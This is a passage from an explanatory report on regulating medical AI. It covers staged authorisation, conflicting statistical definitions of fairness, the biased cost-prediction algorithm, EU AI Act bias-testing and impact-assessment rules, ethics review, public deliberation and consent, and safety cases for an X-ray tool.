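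This scheme may be reasonable for acne creams, because most errors would cause irritation or delay better treatment, and a patient can stop using a cream. A single mistake by a system that adjusts insulin doses can kill, so the same 500 clean cases would be far too few.

### Earlier access and unresolved risk

Staged authorisation gives some patients a useful product sooner and exposes others to a harmful one before anyone knows which it is. Suppose there is a probability *q* that a new tool is beneficial and would prevent *B* deaths in its first year. Otherwise it is harmful and would cause *H* deaths over a full year. If monitoring detects the harm after a fraction *f* of the year and hospitals then stop using the tool, the expected number of deaths prevented is

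*qB* − (1 − *q*)*fH*.

If the tool has a 60% chance of preventing ten deaths and a 40% chance of causing 20, releasing it without effective monitoring would cause a net two deaths on average. If monitoring detected the harm within three months, early release would prevent a net four deaths on average. The argument for earlier access therefore depends heavily on how quickly a hospital can recognise harm.

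The comparison with learner drivers is less reassuring for products whose errors take longer to notice. A driving instructor sees a mistake immediately and can brake, and a clinician who checks a drafted note can correct an error within minutes. But a cancer that the X-ray tool misses may remain hidden for a year, so even close supervision would give little early protection against missed cancers unless a second radiologist read every image independently.

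The formula also leaves out who benefits, who is harmed, and whether they agreed to the risk. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says in its foreword that the system must keep out technologies that are "not yet ready". Staged authorisation would admit some products before anyone knows whether they are ready, so the first stage should be small and patients should be able to get ordinary care instead.

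The strongest argument for early supervised use is that some problems appear only in real clinics, as with the TORTUS safeguard. But monitoring a single group of users cannot show whether their patients would have done better without the tool. Running the supervised stage as a stepped-wedge trial would provide that comparison, so the patients who took the early risk would contribute much better evidence for the care of later patients.

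## Measurements of fairness

The X-ray company has split its archive results by sex, age and hospital to support the claim that its tool works about equally well for different groups. This kind of fairness measurement compares a rate in one group with the same rate in another. The result depends on which groups the company compares, which rate it uses and what it counts as a correct answer.

### Three definitions

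Most disputes about fairness involve one of these definitions:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group. New York's impact ratio is a comparison of this kind.
- **Equal error rates:** the tool misses the same share of the people who have the condition in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of those who don't. The second share is the false-positive rate.
- **Equal predictive value:** the same share of flagged people have the condition in each group, so a flag means the same for everyone.

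*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that equal selection rates may suit hiring or university admissions. They make less sense in diagnosis, because a tool should normally flag a larger share of a group in which the disease is more common. The other two definitions seem reasonable for a medical tool, but a tool usually can't satisfy both.

### Why the definitions conflict

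Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a condition. A tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 60% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with the condition | 900 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 720 | 240 |
| False flags | 480 | 160 |
| People without the condition | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| False-positive rate | 23% | 6% |

A healthy person in group A is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. Nobody programmed the tool to do this. With a predictive value of 60%, every three correct flags come with two false ones. Group A has three times as many correct flags, so it also has three times as many false ones, and fewer healthy people to share them. For a prevalence *p* and a positive predictive value PPV, Chouldechova's equation gives

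false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ. The company could instead equalise the error rates, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. But then 77% of flags would be correct in group A and only 47% in group B, so a doctor would have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the patient's group.

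This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were true, which was possible because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data (51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants).

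*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. It considers three requirements. The first is calibration, which means that of the people in each group with a score of 20%, about 20% have the condition. The second is that people with the condition have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people without it do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. It can approximately meet them only if its predictions are close to perfect or the condition is almost equally common in both groups. The proof applies to any method of scoring, including a doctor's judgement.

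Chouldechova's equation covers a single yes-or-no flag and has one more exception, which few medical tools come close to meeting. If a tool's flags are always correct, its false-positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses some cases.

### The algorithm that predicted costs

All these definitions assume that the recorded outcome is the right one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption for an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

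The algorithm did not use race. It predicted healthcare costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The algorithm was well calibrated and appeared fair when judged by cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Probable reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust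 in the health system and doctors' behaviour. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs accurately.

A simulation measured the size of the problem by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%, a simulated result that no real algorithm achieved. When new models were trained on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black if it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was less effective at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted costs.

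The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but their review had corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

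### Evidence for the target

A developer therefore needs evidence that the target measures what the tool is meant to assess, and does so equally well in each group. Accurate predictions of the target are not evidence of either. The original algorithm predicted its target accurately, and the problem appeared only when somebody compared its scores with a different measure.

The X-ray company could make a similar mistake by counting only diagnosed cancers. Suppose two groups have 100 cancers each, and the tool marks 90 in the first and 80 in the second. Doctors eventually diagnose all 10 unmarked cancers in the first group, but only 9 of the 20 in the second, because its members have more trouble getting a CT scan. The measured sensitivity is then about 90% in both groups (90/100 and 80/89), although the true sensitivity is 90% in the first and 80% in the second.

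This risk is realistic. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* cites a study in which non-White patients were less likely than White patients to follow recommendations for further checks after a scan happened to show a lung nodule. To test its target, the company could compare cancer stage at diagnosis and lung cancer deaths across the groups. If one group's cancers tend to be found later, its diagnosis records are probably missing some cases.

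### How often anyone reports subgroup results

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the size of a subgroup and the product's performance in it, including eight that did so for race or ethnicity. Reporting was not clearly better in newer studies, and the review found no sign that manufacturers' sponsorship affected it.

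Regulators' public files contain even less. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found subgroup results in 60 of 691 device summaries: 49 by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% of summaries from 2024 reported participants' sex, but this does not show how well the device worked for each sex. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any approved product it covered. Three products did have reported differences between makes of scanner, so companies can break down their results when they choose to. Regulators may have seen results that are not in the public files.

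Researchers who look for performance gaps between groups often find them. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test of models on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, at a threshold that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%. In identifying X-rays with no abnormality, the models' sensitivity minus their false-positive rate was 7–8% lower for women than the average across groups. In detecting fluid around the lungs, it was 11–12% lower for Black patients than the average. Similar AUCs in two groups would not rule out such gaps at the threshold a hospital uses.

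### Changing only the patient's label

Researchers can also test a language model by giving it the same written case several times and changing only the patient's sex, race or income. Since the clinical details stay the same, any difference in the answers must be due to the changed characteristic or to chance.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a large test of this kind, in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over OpenAI's older GPT-4o, so a developer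 can't assume that a newer model is fairer.

Other results vary widely. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to exam questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), and the most stable model changed 16.0% of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. It also cites an audit that used patients' actual outcomes to judge which changes were harmful, and found harmful changes linked to homelessness, age and psychiatric history, but none linked to race, language or insurance.

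A changed answer is not always a sign of bias. Language models' answers can vary even when the case stays the same, so researchers should also repeat the unchanged case and subtract that variation. Some changes are also correct. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain. A model's results on written cases also may not carry over to real use, as in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

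### Small groups

A study may find no difference between groups because it was too small to detect one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the confidence intervals included differences large enough to matter clinically.

To show that there is no disparity, a company has to set a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it, much as MASAI did for interval cancers. If the X-ray tool finds 45 of 50 cancers in men and 45 of 50 in women, the measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 percentage points in men's favour to 12 in women's. Showing that the difference is below five points would take about 280 cancers in each group, even if the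 measured sensitivities were identical. If one in 100 GP patients has cancer, that requires about 28,000 X-rays per group.

An overall figure reveals little about a small group. If a group accounts for a share *x* of the cases, and overall sensitivity is *S*, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*.

Walston and colleagues applied this formula to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of patients were women. Sensitivity could have been as low as 66% for women, and zero for a group that made up 14% of patients. These are the lowest values mathematically consistent with the overall figure, not estimates. According to the review, 14 of the 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software may be too small to compare men and women.

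Dividing patients into smaller groups makes this worse, but some gaps are visible only in those groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that disparities can be larger where groups overlap, for example among Black women. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level. The company should therefore choose its main comparisons before it sees the results, and check any unexpected gap on new data.

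### Missing data and the strict-necessity test

A company can't compare groups of patients without data on who belongs to each group. Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not make a tool fair, as the cost algorithm showed, and image models can infer demographic information that was not provided. The available categories may also be poor. Researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale to group patients by skin tone, but it was not designed for that purpose, and some studies cast doubt on whether its results are repeatable.

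European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity and health but not age or sex. Article 4a of the amended AI Act, on EUR-Lex, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary". Besides showing that other data would not work, and recording why, the provider has to:

- limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
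- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test than strict necessity. Europe's data protection authorities recommended keeping strict necessity, according to the National Law Review, and the law firm Cooley reports that legislators restored it. Article 4a now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and the providers and users of other AI systems. It permits these organisations to test for bias but does not require them to.

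The rule protects patients from a company that collects their ethnicity for a fairness test and then uses it for something else. It also makes good tests harder, because a company that deletes the data after correcting one version may have no data to check the next one, and collecting enough records from a small group may take years. Hospitals could instead run the software on their own patients and send the company only the totals for each group. Several hospitals could then combine their results without sharing anyone's records, though very small totals might still identify someone.

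### What the measurements leave to judgement

A good study can establish that a disparity exists and estimate its size, or show that any disparity is smaller than a stated margin. It can't determine how large a disparity is acceptable. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of human staff, analysed more than 30,000 visits to a hospital in Jerusalem. The differences it found between men and women were statistically significant but too small to plausibly affect care.

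Someone also has to decide which disparity matters most, based on what a flag leads to. If a flag gets a patient extra help, as with the cost algorithm, sick patients who are not flagged lose the most, so differences in sensitivity deserve the most attention. Unequal false-positive rates matter more if a flag leads to a biopsy than if a radiologist can dismiss it in seconds.

Whether a disparity is justified depends on facts outside the table. Suppose group A in the earlier example consists of smokers and group B of non-smokers. Many people would accept more false alarms among smokers in order to find more cancers. If group A were instead an ethnic minority with more disease because its members live near polluting factories, the same disparity (23% versus 6%) might seem like a second injustice. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Justifying such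 value judgements is a matter for ethical review and public deliberation.

A tool can have equal error rates across groups and still be dangerous. ChatGPT Health sent 52% of emergency cases to less urgent care than they needed, which would be unsafe even if the rate were the same for every group. A company could also close a gap by making its tool worse for the group it serves best, without helping any other group.

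Measurements of fairness can refute specific claims, even if a company can always choose a definition that its tool satisfies. If the X-ray tool finds 90% of cancers in men and 70% in women, in a study large enough to rule out chance, the company can't claim that it detects cancer equally well in both, even if its predictive values are equal. If a tool misses more cancers and also raises more false alarms in one group than in another, different prevalences don't make that unavoidable, so the company needs another explanation. For the cost algorithm, measurement refuted the assumption that patients with equal scores had equal needs, and the manufacturer began working on a new target.

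## Ethics review, public deliberation and consent

In the imagined hospital where software reorders the X-ray queue, the average wait falls but people with scoliosis wait longer. Anyone who concludes that the hospital should stop using the software relies on a further premise, such as "no group should wait longer so that others can wait less". A study can measure the waits but cannot establish that premise. Philosophers call this the gap between facts and values, and usually trace it to David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

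Evidence can still change a value judgement. Someone may defend the new queue because they believe people with scoliosis have a separate route, and a phone call to the hospital can show that they don't. Evidence can also reveal inconsistency. If the hospital refused last year to accept longer waits for wheelchair users, it needs a reason to treat people with scoliosis differently.

### Acceptance and acceptability

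People accept a system when they agree to it or at least put up with it. A system is acceptable if its use is justified, whether or not people accept it. Taebi (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that acceptance and acceptability each need the other. There are three main views of what makes a system acceptable.

On one view, a system is acceptable if it satisfies principles that we have good reason to hold. Medical ethicists often use four: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. This view explains why wide acceptance is not enough. American health systems accepted the algorithm that predicted costs, and doctors worked with it, yet it offered Black patients less help than equally sick White patients. The view is less useful when principles conflict. In the X-ray queue, the principle of doing good supports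 using the software, but justice may count against it, and the four principles include no rule for weighing one against the other.

Another view is that a decision is acceptable if the procedure behind it was fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed that health bodies should publish their reasons, rely on reasons that affected people can recognise as relevant, and allow appeals, and that someone should enforce these requirements. People who disagree about the queue could still accept a decision made this way. But a fair procedure can reach a bad result. John Rawls contrasted a fair lottery, where any outcome is fair, with a criminal trial, which can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Decisions about medical AI are more like the trial. A fairly chosen panel that saw only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs might reasonably have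 approved it, and the algorithm would still have been unjust.

The remaining view is that a system is acceptable if the people it affects accept it. They have to live with the results and may know of harms that experts overlook. However, people also accept poor care when they do not recognise it or have no alternative, as some of Penda's patients may have done when given inappropriate medicines. Patients may also reject a safe tool because of a false rumour that its maker sells their scans. Publicity might raise acceptance without making a tool more acceptable, though ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, doubts that PR campaigns would produce confidence.

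The Faculty of Public Health treats public acceptability as one ethical principle alongside justification, proportionality, fairness and transparency. This seems right, because principles can rule some systems out and a fair procedure can settle choices that the principles leave open. If affected people object, somebody should check the principles and the procedure for omissions.

### Research ethics committees

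A research ethics committee, independent of the researchers, reviews a study before it starts. Its members ask whether the knowledge the study is likely to produce justifies the risks, how the researchers will choose participants and what they will tell them. The committee can refuse permission, which gives it more power than most forms of ethics review. For a trial in which clinicians don't see the software's output, it could require someone to review urgent alerts.

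But the committee approves a study rather than a product. Under American federal rules, committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. If a committee approved the X-ray company's six-month study, that approval is evidence that the study was acceptable to run, but not that hospitals may use the tool for the next ten years.

The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees all clinical trials of AI health technologies in the NHS, but some uses of AI never reach an ethics committee. A hospital that tries out a tool and measures the results may regard this as service improvement, which generally doesn't need ethics review. HRA (2026) asked the UK's National Commission for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research.

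### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation describes in advance whom a system could harm and what it will do about it. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. These private providers can include healthcare organisations, according to the Act's recital 96, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*. Organisations that use AI for credit scoring, or to price life and health insurance, must also do this assessment.

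Under *Article 27* of the amended Act, the organisation has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, and must update the assessment if something changes.

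The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A public hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients will need an assessment, while one that uses an AI X-ray tool will not, although both tools can harm patients. The duty starts in December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already on sale by then, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the duty is only a minimum and that national authorities may examine systems more rigorously.

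In a good assessment, a hospital considers the effects on particular people before committing to a product. If triage software asks questions in one language, the hospital has to write down what happens to patients who do not speak it. But Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the hospital must stop, and the authority does not have to approve the results it receives. The assessment is written by the hospital that wants the software, and the article does not require it to consult the people affected.

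The July 2026 amendments may have weakened the rights assessment further. The original text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, required it to "complement" the data protection assessment that organisations often already have to do. To avoid duplication, the new text lets an organisation refer to the data protection assessment, or copy from it, wherever it already meets a duty. EDRi worries that organisations will claim the older document covers everything, when in practice most of these documents concentrate on data security. A triage system that keeps every record secure could still send the wrong patients home. How far this happens will depend partly on the official template the European Commission is preparing.

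### Ethics-based audits

An ethics-based audit compares an organisation's conduct with ethical principles, often ones it has adopted itself. The best-known case study is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), in which Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent such an audit.

Earlier research had concentrated on metrics and ways of displaying results, but at AstraZeneca the main difficulties were common to large organisations. The company had to apply the same standards across units that made their own decisions, settle which systems the audit would cover, get staff to change how they worked and find out whether any of this improved outcomes. If departments disagreed about which of their programs were AI, the fairness of the company's AI would be hard to check.

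The study is good evidence of what such an audit involves, but weak evidence that audits make AI more ethical, because it followed one company with no comparison and measuring outcomes was one of the unsolved problems. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research. An audit of this kind can show that a company broke its own commitments, but not whether those commitments were adequate.

### Surveys

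Large surveys measure acceptance precisely. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports that 54% of 8,000 members of the British public and 80% of 2,027 NHS staff supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. A hospital that asked only its staff would therefore overestimate public support.

Opinion also varied by socioeconomic group. The lowest of the six groups, which includes casual workers and people who depend on state benefits, was the only one in which more people expected AI to make the quality of care worse (28%) than to improve it (22%).

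The Health Foundation also made respondents choose between pairs of aims. 72% preferred having a lot of evidence that AI tools work to getting the tools quickly, and 70% preferred a human check to the fastest possible test results. Respondents split evenly between accuracy and being able to explain a result. In an experiment within the survey, half the respondents read that staff would check the AI's decisions and half read that staff would not. Support was much lower among those who read that staff would not check, especially for diagnosis and treatment.

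However, answers depend on the question. In a King's College London survey in March 2026, 41% of men were comfortable with their NHS data being used to train AI if the data could identify them, and 49% if it could not. The figures for women were 24% and 32%. Many respondents in both surveys had hardly considered the subject. A respondent who ticks "support" may be picturing a tool that drafts letters or one that reads scans on its own.

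### The UK commission's public deliberation

Public deliberation gives people time and information before asking what they think. In a citizens' jury, a small group hears from experts, questions them and tries to agree on recommendations. *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* (2021) explains that the aim is to draw on the public's own expertise. Organisers also need to decide whether participants should speak as patients or as members of the public. A patient may know what it is like to wait for a diagnosis, while a taxpayer may think harder about what else the money could buy.

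The UK's National Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA. Most of them probably answered surveys. Only 78 took part in the main deliberation, which Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026. They came from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, broadly reflected the wider population, and met in three workshops, online and in person. Experts briefed them, and they discussed real uses of AI and different ways of regulating it.

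The participants saw benefits in medical AI, particularly less paperwork, but attached conditions. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* and the commission's announcement report these:

- **Accuracy:** this came first. A tool should generally be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be, given enough time in a real-world setting.
- **Human oversight:** AI should support clinicians and not replace them, above all in diagnosis and other high-risk uses.
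- **Safety before speed:** shorter waits are valuable, but only once accuracy and oversight are assured.
- **Rules in proportion to risk:** diagnostic tools should face stricter requirements than administrative ones.
- **Monitoring:** somebody should keep checking a tool after release, with clear accountability and a regulator able to intervene.
- **No group left worse off:** AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

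*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes public support as conditional on strong safeguards.

The regulator also commissioned the charity coalition National Voices to hold three online workshops, because a minority that makes up 5% of the population would have only about four members in a group of 78. The workshops involved 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed software that writes clinical notes, an AI system for triage and booking, and a diagnostic tool. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* reports broad support among these participants too, provided that patients can speak to a professional when they need to. People with a learning disability set firm limits on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and carers feared that people who struggle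 with technology would get worse care than others.

### What these findings can justify

The deliberation produced a set of conditions that people reached after hearing the arguments. It cannot be used to estimate what percentage of the public holds a view, because even a random sample of 78 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and people who spend several days discussing regulation may differ from those who don't. Accuracy tied with explainability in the survey but came first in the workshops. Discussion may have changed people's minds, though the participants and the questions also differed.

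A regulator can reasonably treat these conditions as a starting point and expect a company that fails one to explain why its tool should be allowed anyway. Some of them also provide the standard needed to judge measurements. Under "at least as good as the relevant clinician, given enough time", the X-ray company would have to compare its tool with an unhurried radiologist rather than a tired one at the end of a shift. The condition on groups would count against the new X-ray queue unless the hospital found another way to get people with scoliosis their reports on time.

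Participants' views carry more weight on what AI should achieve than on how to achieve it. They wanted human oversight as a safeguard, but radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the experiments described earlier, and doctors corrected very little of the bias in the cost algorithm. A company that adds a human check meets the condition participants stated but may not provide the safety they wanted, so it should also show that the check catches errors.

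A majority also cannot give up protections on behalf of a minority. If 70 of the 78 had been content for people with scoliosis to wait longer, those patients could still object that the others had nothing to lose.

### Individual consent

Consent has a moral force that a survey lacks, because it comes from the person who bears the risk. But patients can consent only to what they know about. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults found that people were unsure whether AI was used in their healthcare and wanted to be told if it was.

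Consent is also weaker evidence of ethical acceptability when refusing has serious drawbacks. If the alternative to an AI appointment tomorrow is seeing a doctor in six weeks, a patient's agreement mainly shows that they don't want to wait that long. Some patients, such as those who arrive unconscious, cannot consent at all.

AI systems can affect people who have not consented to their use. A patient can refuse to have software mark their X-ray, and the radiologist will read the plain image. But when software reorders a queue, a patient who refuses still moves back when others move up. Consent from some patients is therefore not enough, and the hospital has to justify the queue to everyone in it.

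### Ethics assurance arguments

An ethics assurance argument uses evidence that a hospital board might otherwise receive separately, such as the committee's letter, the survey, the trial and the fairness figures, to support a single claim, much as engineers argue for safety. Christopher Burr and David Leslie set out one method in *Ethical assurance* (2022). A development team first reflects on what could go wrong ethically, then acts on those concerns during the project, and finally justifies the result with claims and evidence that other people can challenge.

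*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) offers a reusable template. Its top claim is that it is ethically acceptable to use a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. To support this, the developer argues that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Judging that distribution first requires separate arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy. Transparency supports these arguments, because nobody can check them without information.

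For the X-ray tool, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: patients with cancer get a diagnosis sooner | Randomised trial | Whether the gain is worth the money and staff time |
| Harm: the remaining risks are tolerable | Tests on GP patients; monitoring | How many unnecessary CT scans one earlier diagnosis justifies |
| Autonomy: patients know about the tool, and radiologists can overrule it | Patient interviews; records of dismissed marks | Whether telling patients is enough, or the hospital must ask them |
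| Fairness: no group carries the risks while others get the benefits | Results and waiting times by group | How much any group may lose |

The last column never becomes empty, however much evidence the company collects. With the table, critics can find and dispute a particular judgement, such as that ten unnecessary scans per earlier diagnosis is acceptable, without having to attack the whole project.

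The people who write the argument also decide which harms it includes. To involve more people in that decision, the Alan Turing Institute held assurance workshops on digital mental health tools with developers, researchers and policymakers. It also held a separate workshop for users, which a mental health charity helped to run so that users had proper support.

There is little evidence yet that such arguments lead to better decisions. Porter and colleagues demonstrate their template on an imaginary robot taxi service. Burr's method has since become an online tool called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to a computer simulation of British airspace. They argued only about accuracy and realism and left ethics and safety for later. That is reasonable for a research simulator, and they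 state that they do not yet claim to have assured the simulator. But a reader who saw only the tool's name could assume that they had examined the ethics.

### Ethics washing and vague principles

Critics call ethical activity "ethics washing" when its purpose is to improve an organisation's image or avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 as a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He had helped to draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including state scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, other members had these "red lines" removed, and the guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns".

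The charge is sometimes true, but ethics work can still have value, because a company can commission a sound review for selfish reasons. Ethical debate can also prepare the way for law. The AI Act, for example, later banned social scoring, although it does not cover military systems. To judge whether a review was serious, a hospital could ask who chose the reviewers, whether they could stop the project, whether they have ever stopped one, and whether the company published the findings it disliked. The X-ray company's interviews with 20 patients would be more convincing if the company could name something it changed because of them.

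The other common criticism is that principles such as fairness are too vague to test, so any company can claim to follow them. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that principles work better in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, have long-established professional norms, and answer to bodies that can punish them. AI developers mostly lack these. In a 2018 experiment that supports this worry, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas from their work. Participants told to consider their profession's code of ethics made much the same decisions as the others.

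Defenders reply that principles are only a beginning. Laws use vague words too, such as the AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy, and officials, courts and standards bodies gradually make them precise. A hospital can do the same by turning "the queue is fair" into "no group's median wait rises by more than two days", which it can check within a few months. Choosing that number is still a value judgement, though, and a company that picks its own number can pick a lenient one. The hospital should therefore consult people with scoliosis and then set the limit before it sees the results.

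## Safety cases as arguments that join the evidence

Ethics assurance arguments take their form from the safety case, which engineers developed for hazardous industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one kind of assurance case, a general form whose main claim can concern any property, such as security or fairness. The X-ray company already has test results, design records and error counts. To write a safety case, it has to explain how this evidence supports a single conclusion, so that readers can look for steps that don't hold.

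### The parts of a case

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "using the tool at this hospital is acceptably safe", and gives its context: the software version, the patients, the staff and the meaning of "acceptably safe". No single test could support a claim this broad, so the author divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above them. Assumptions are statements the author relies on without proving, for example that radiologists will go on reading every image.

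Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of defeater in *LLMs as Judges*. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a study in which the tool marked only 70% of cancers. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that the test images came from the wrong kind of patient.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation, claims are "goals" in rectangles, arguments are "strategies" in parallelograms, and evidence items are "solutions" in circles. Arrows with solid heads show which elements support which, and arrows with hollow heads connect a goal to its context or assumptions. A small diamond under a goal marks that part as unfinished.

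The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has only the three elements it is named after. Lee and colleagues explain that a CAE claim must be a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. That rules out "the tool is robust" unless the author says which version is robust against what. GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, whereas a CAE author has to write them into the claims or attach them as notes. For a small case, numbered paragraphs would work too. Diagrams help most when an argument has too many cross-references for readers to keep track of, but a neat diagram can make a weak argument look better than it is.

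### A small case for the X-ray tool

Suppose the company has now tested its tool on GP patients, and the tool marked 180 of 200 cancers. The company then writes a safety case for one hospital. The top claim is that radiologists can use version 1.0 with acceptable safety to help find lung cancer on chest X-rays of adults referred by GPs. "Acceptable" means that radiologists miss no more cancers than they would without the tool, and that false marks lead to no more than an agreed number of CT scans. The case includes the assumption that X-rays at the hospital will continue to look like those in the tests.

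A year later, the hospital buys a new type of scanner that produces sharper images.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | With the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| The tool marks at least 85% of lung cancers in GP patients | 180 of 200 marked (95% confidence interval 85% to 93%) | Falls |
| Radiologists miss no more cancers with the tool than without it | Reader study on X-rays from the old scanners | Falls |
| False marks lead to few unnecessary CT scans | Six months of supervised use | Falls |
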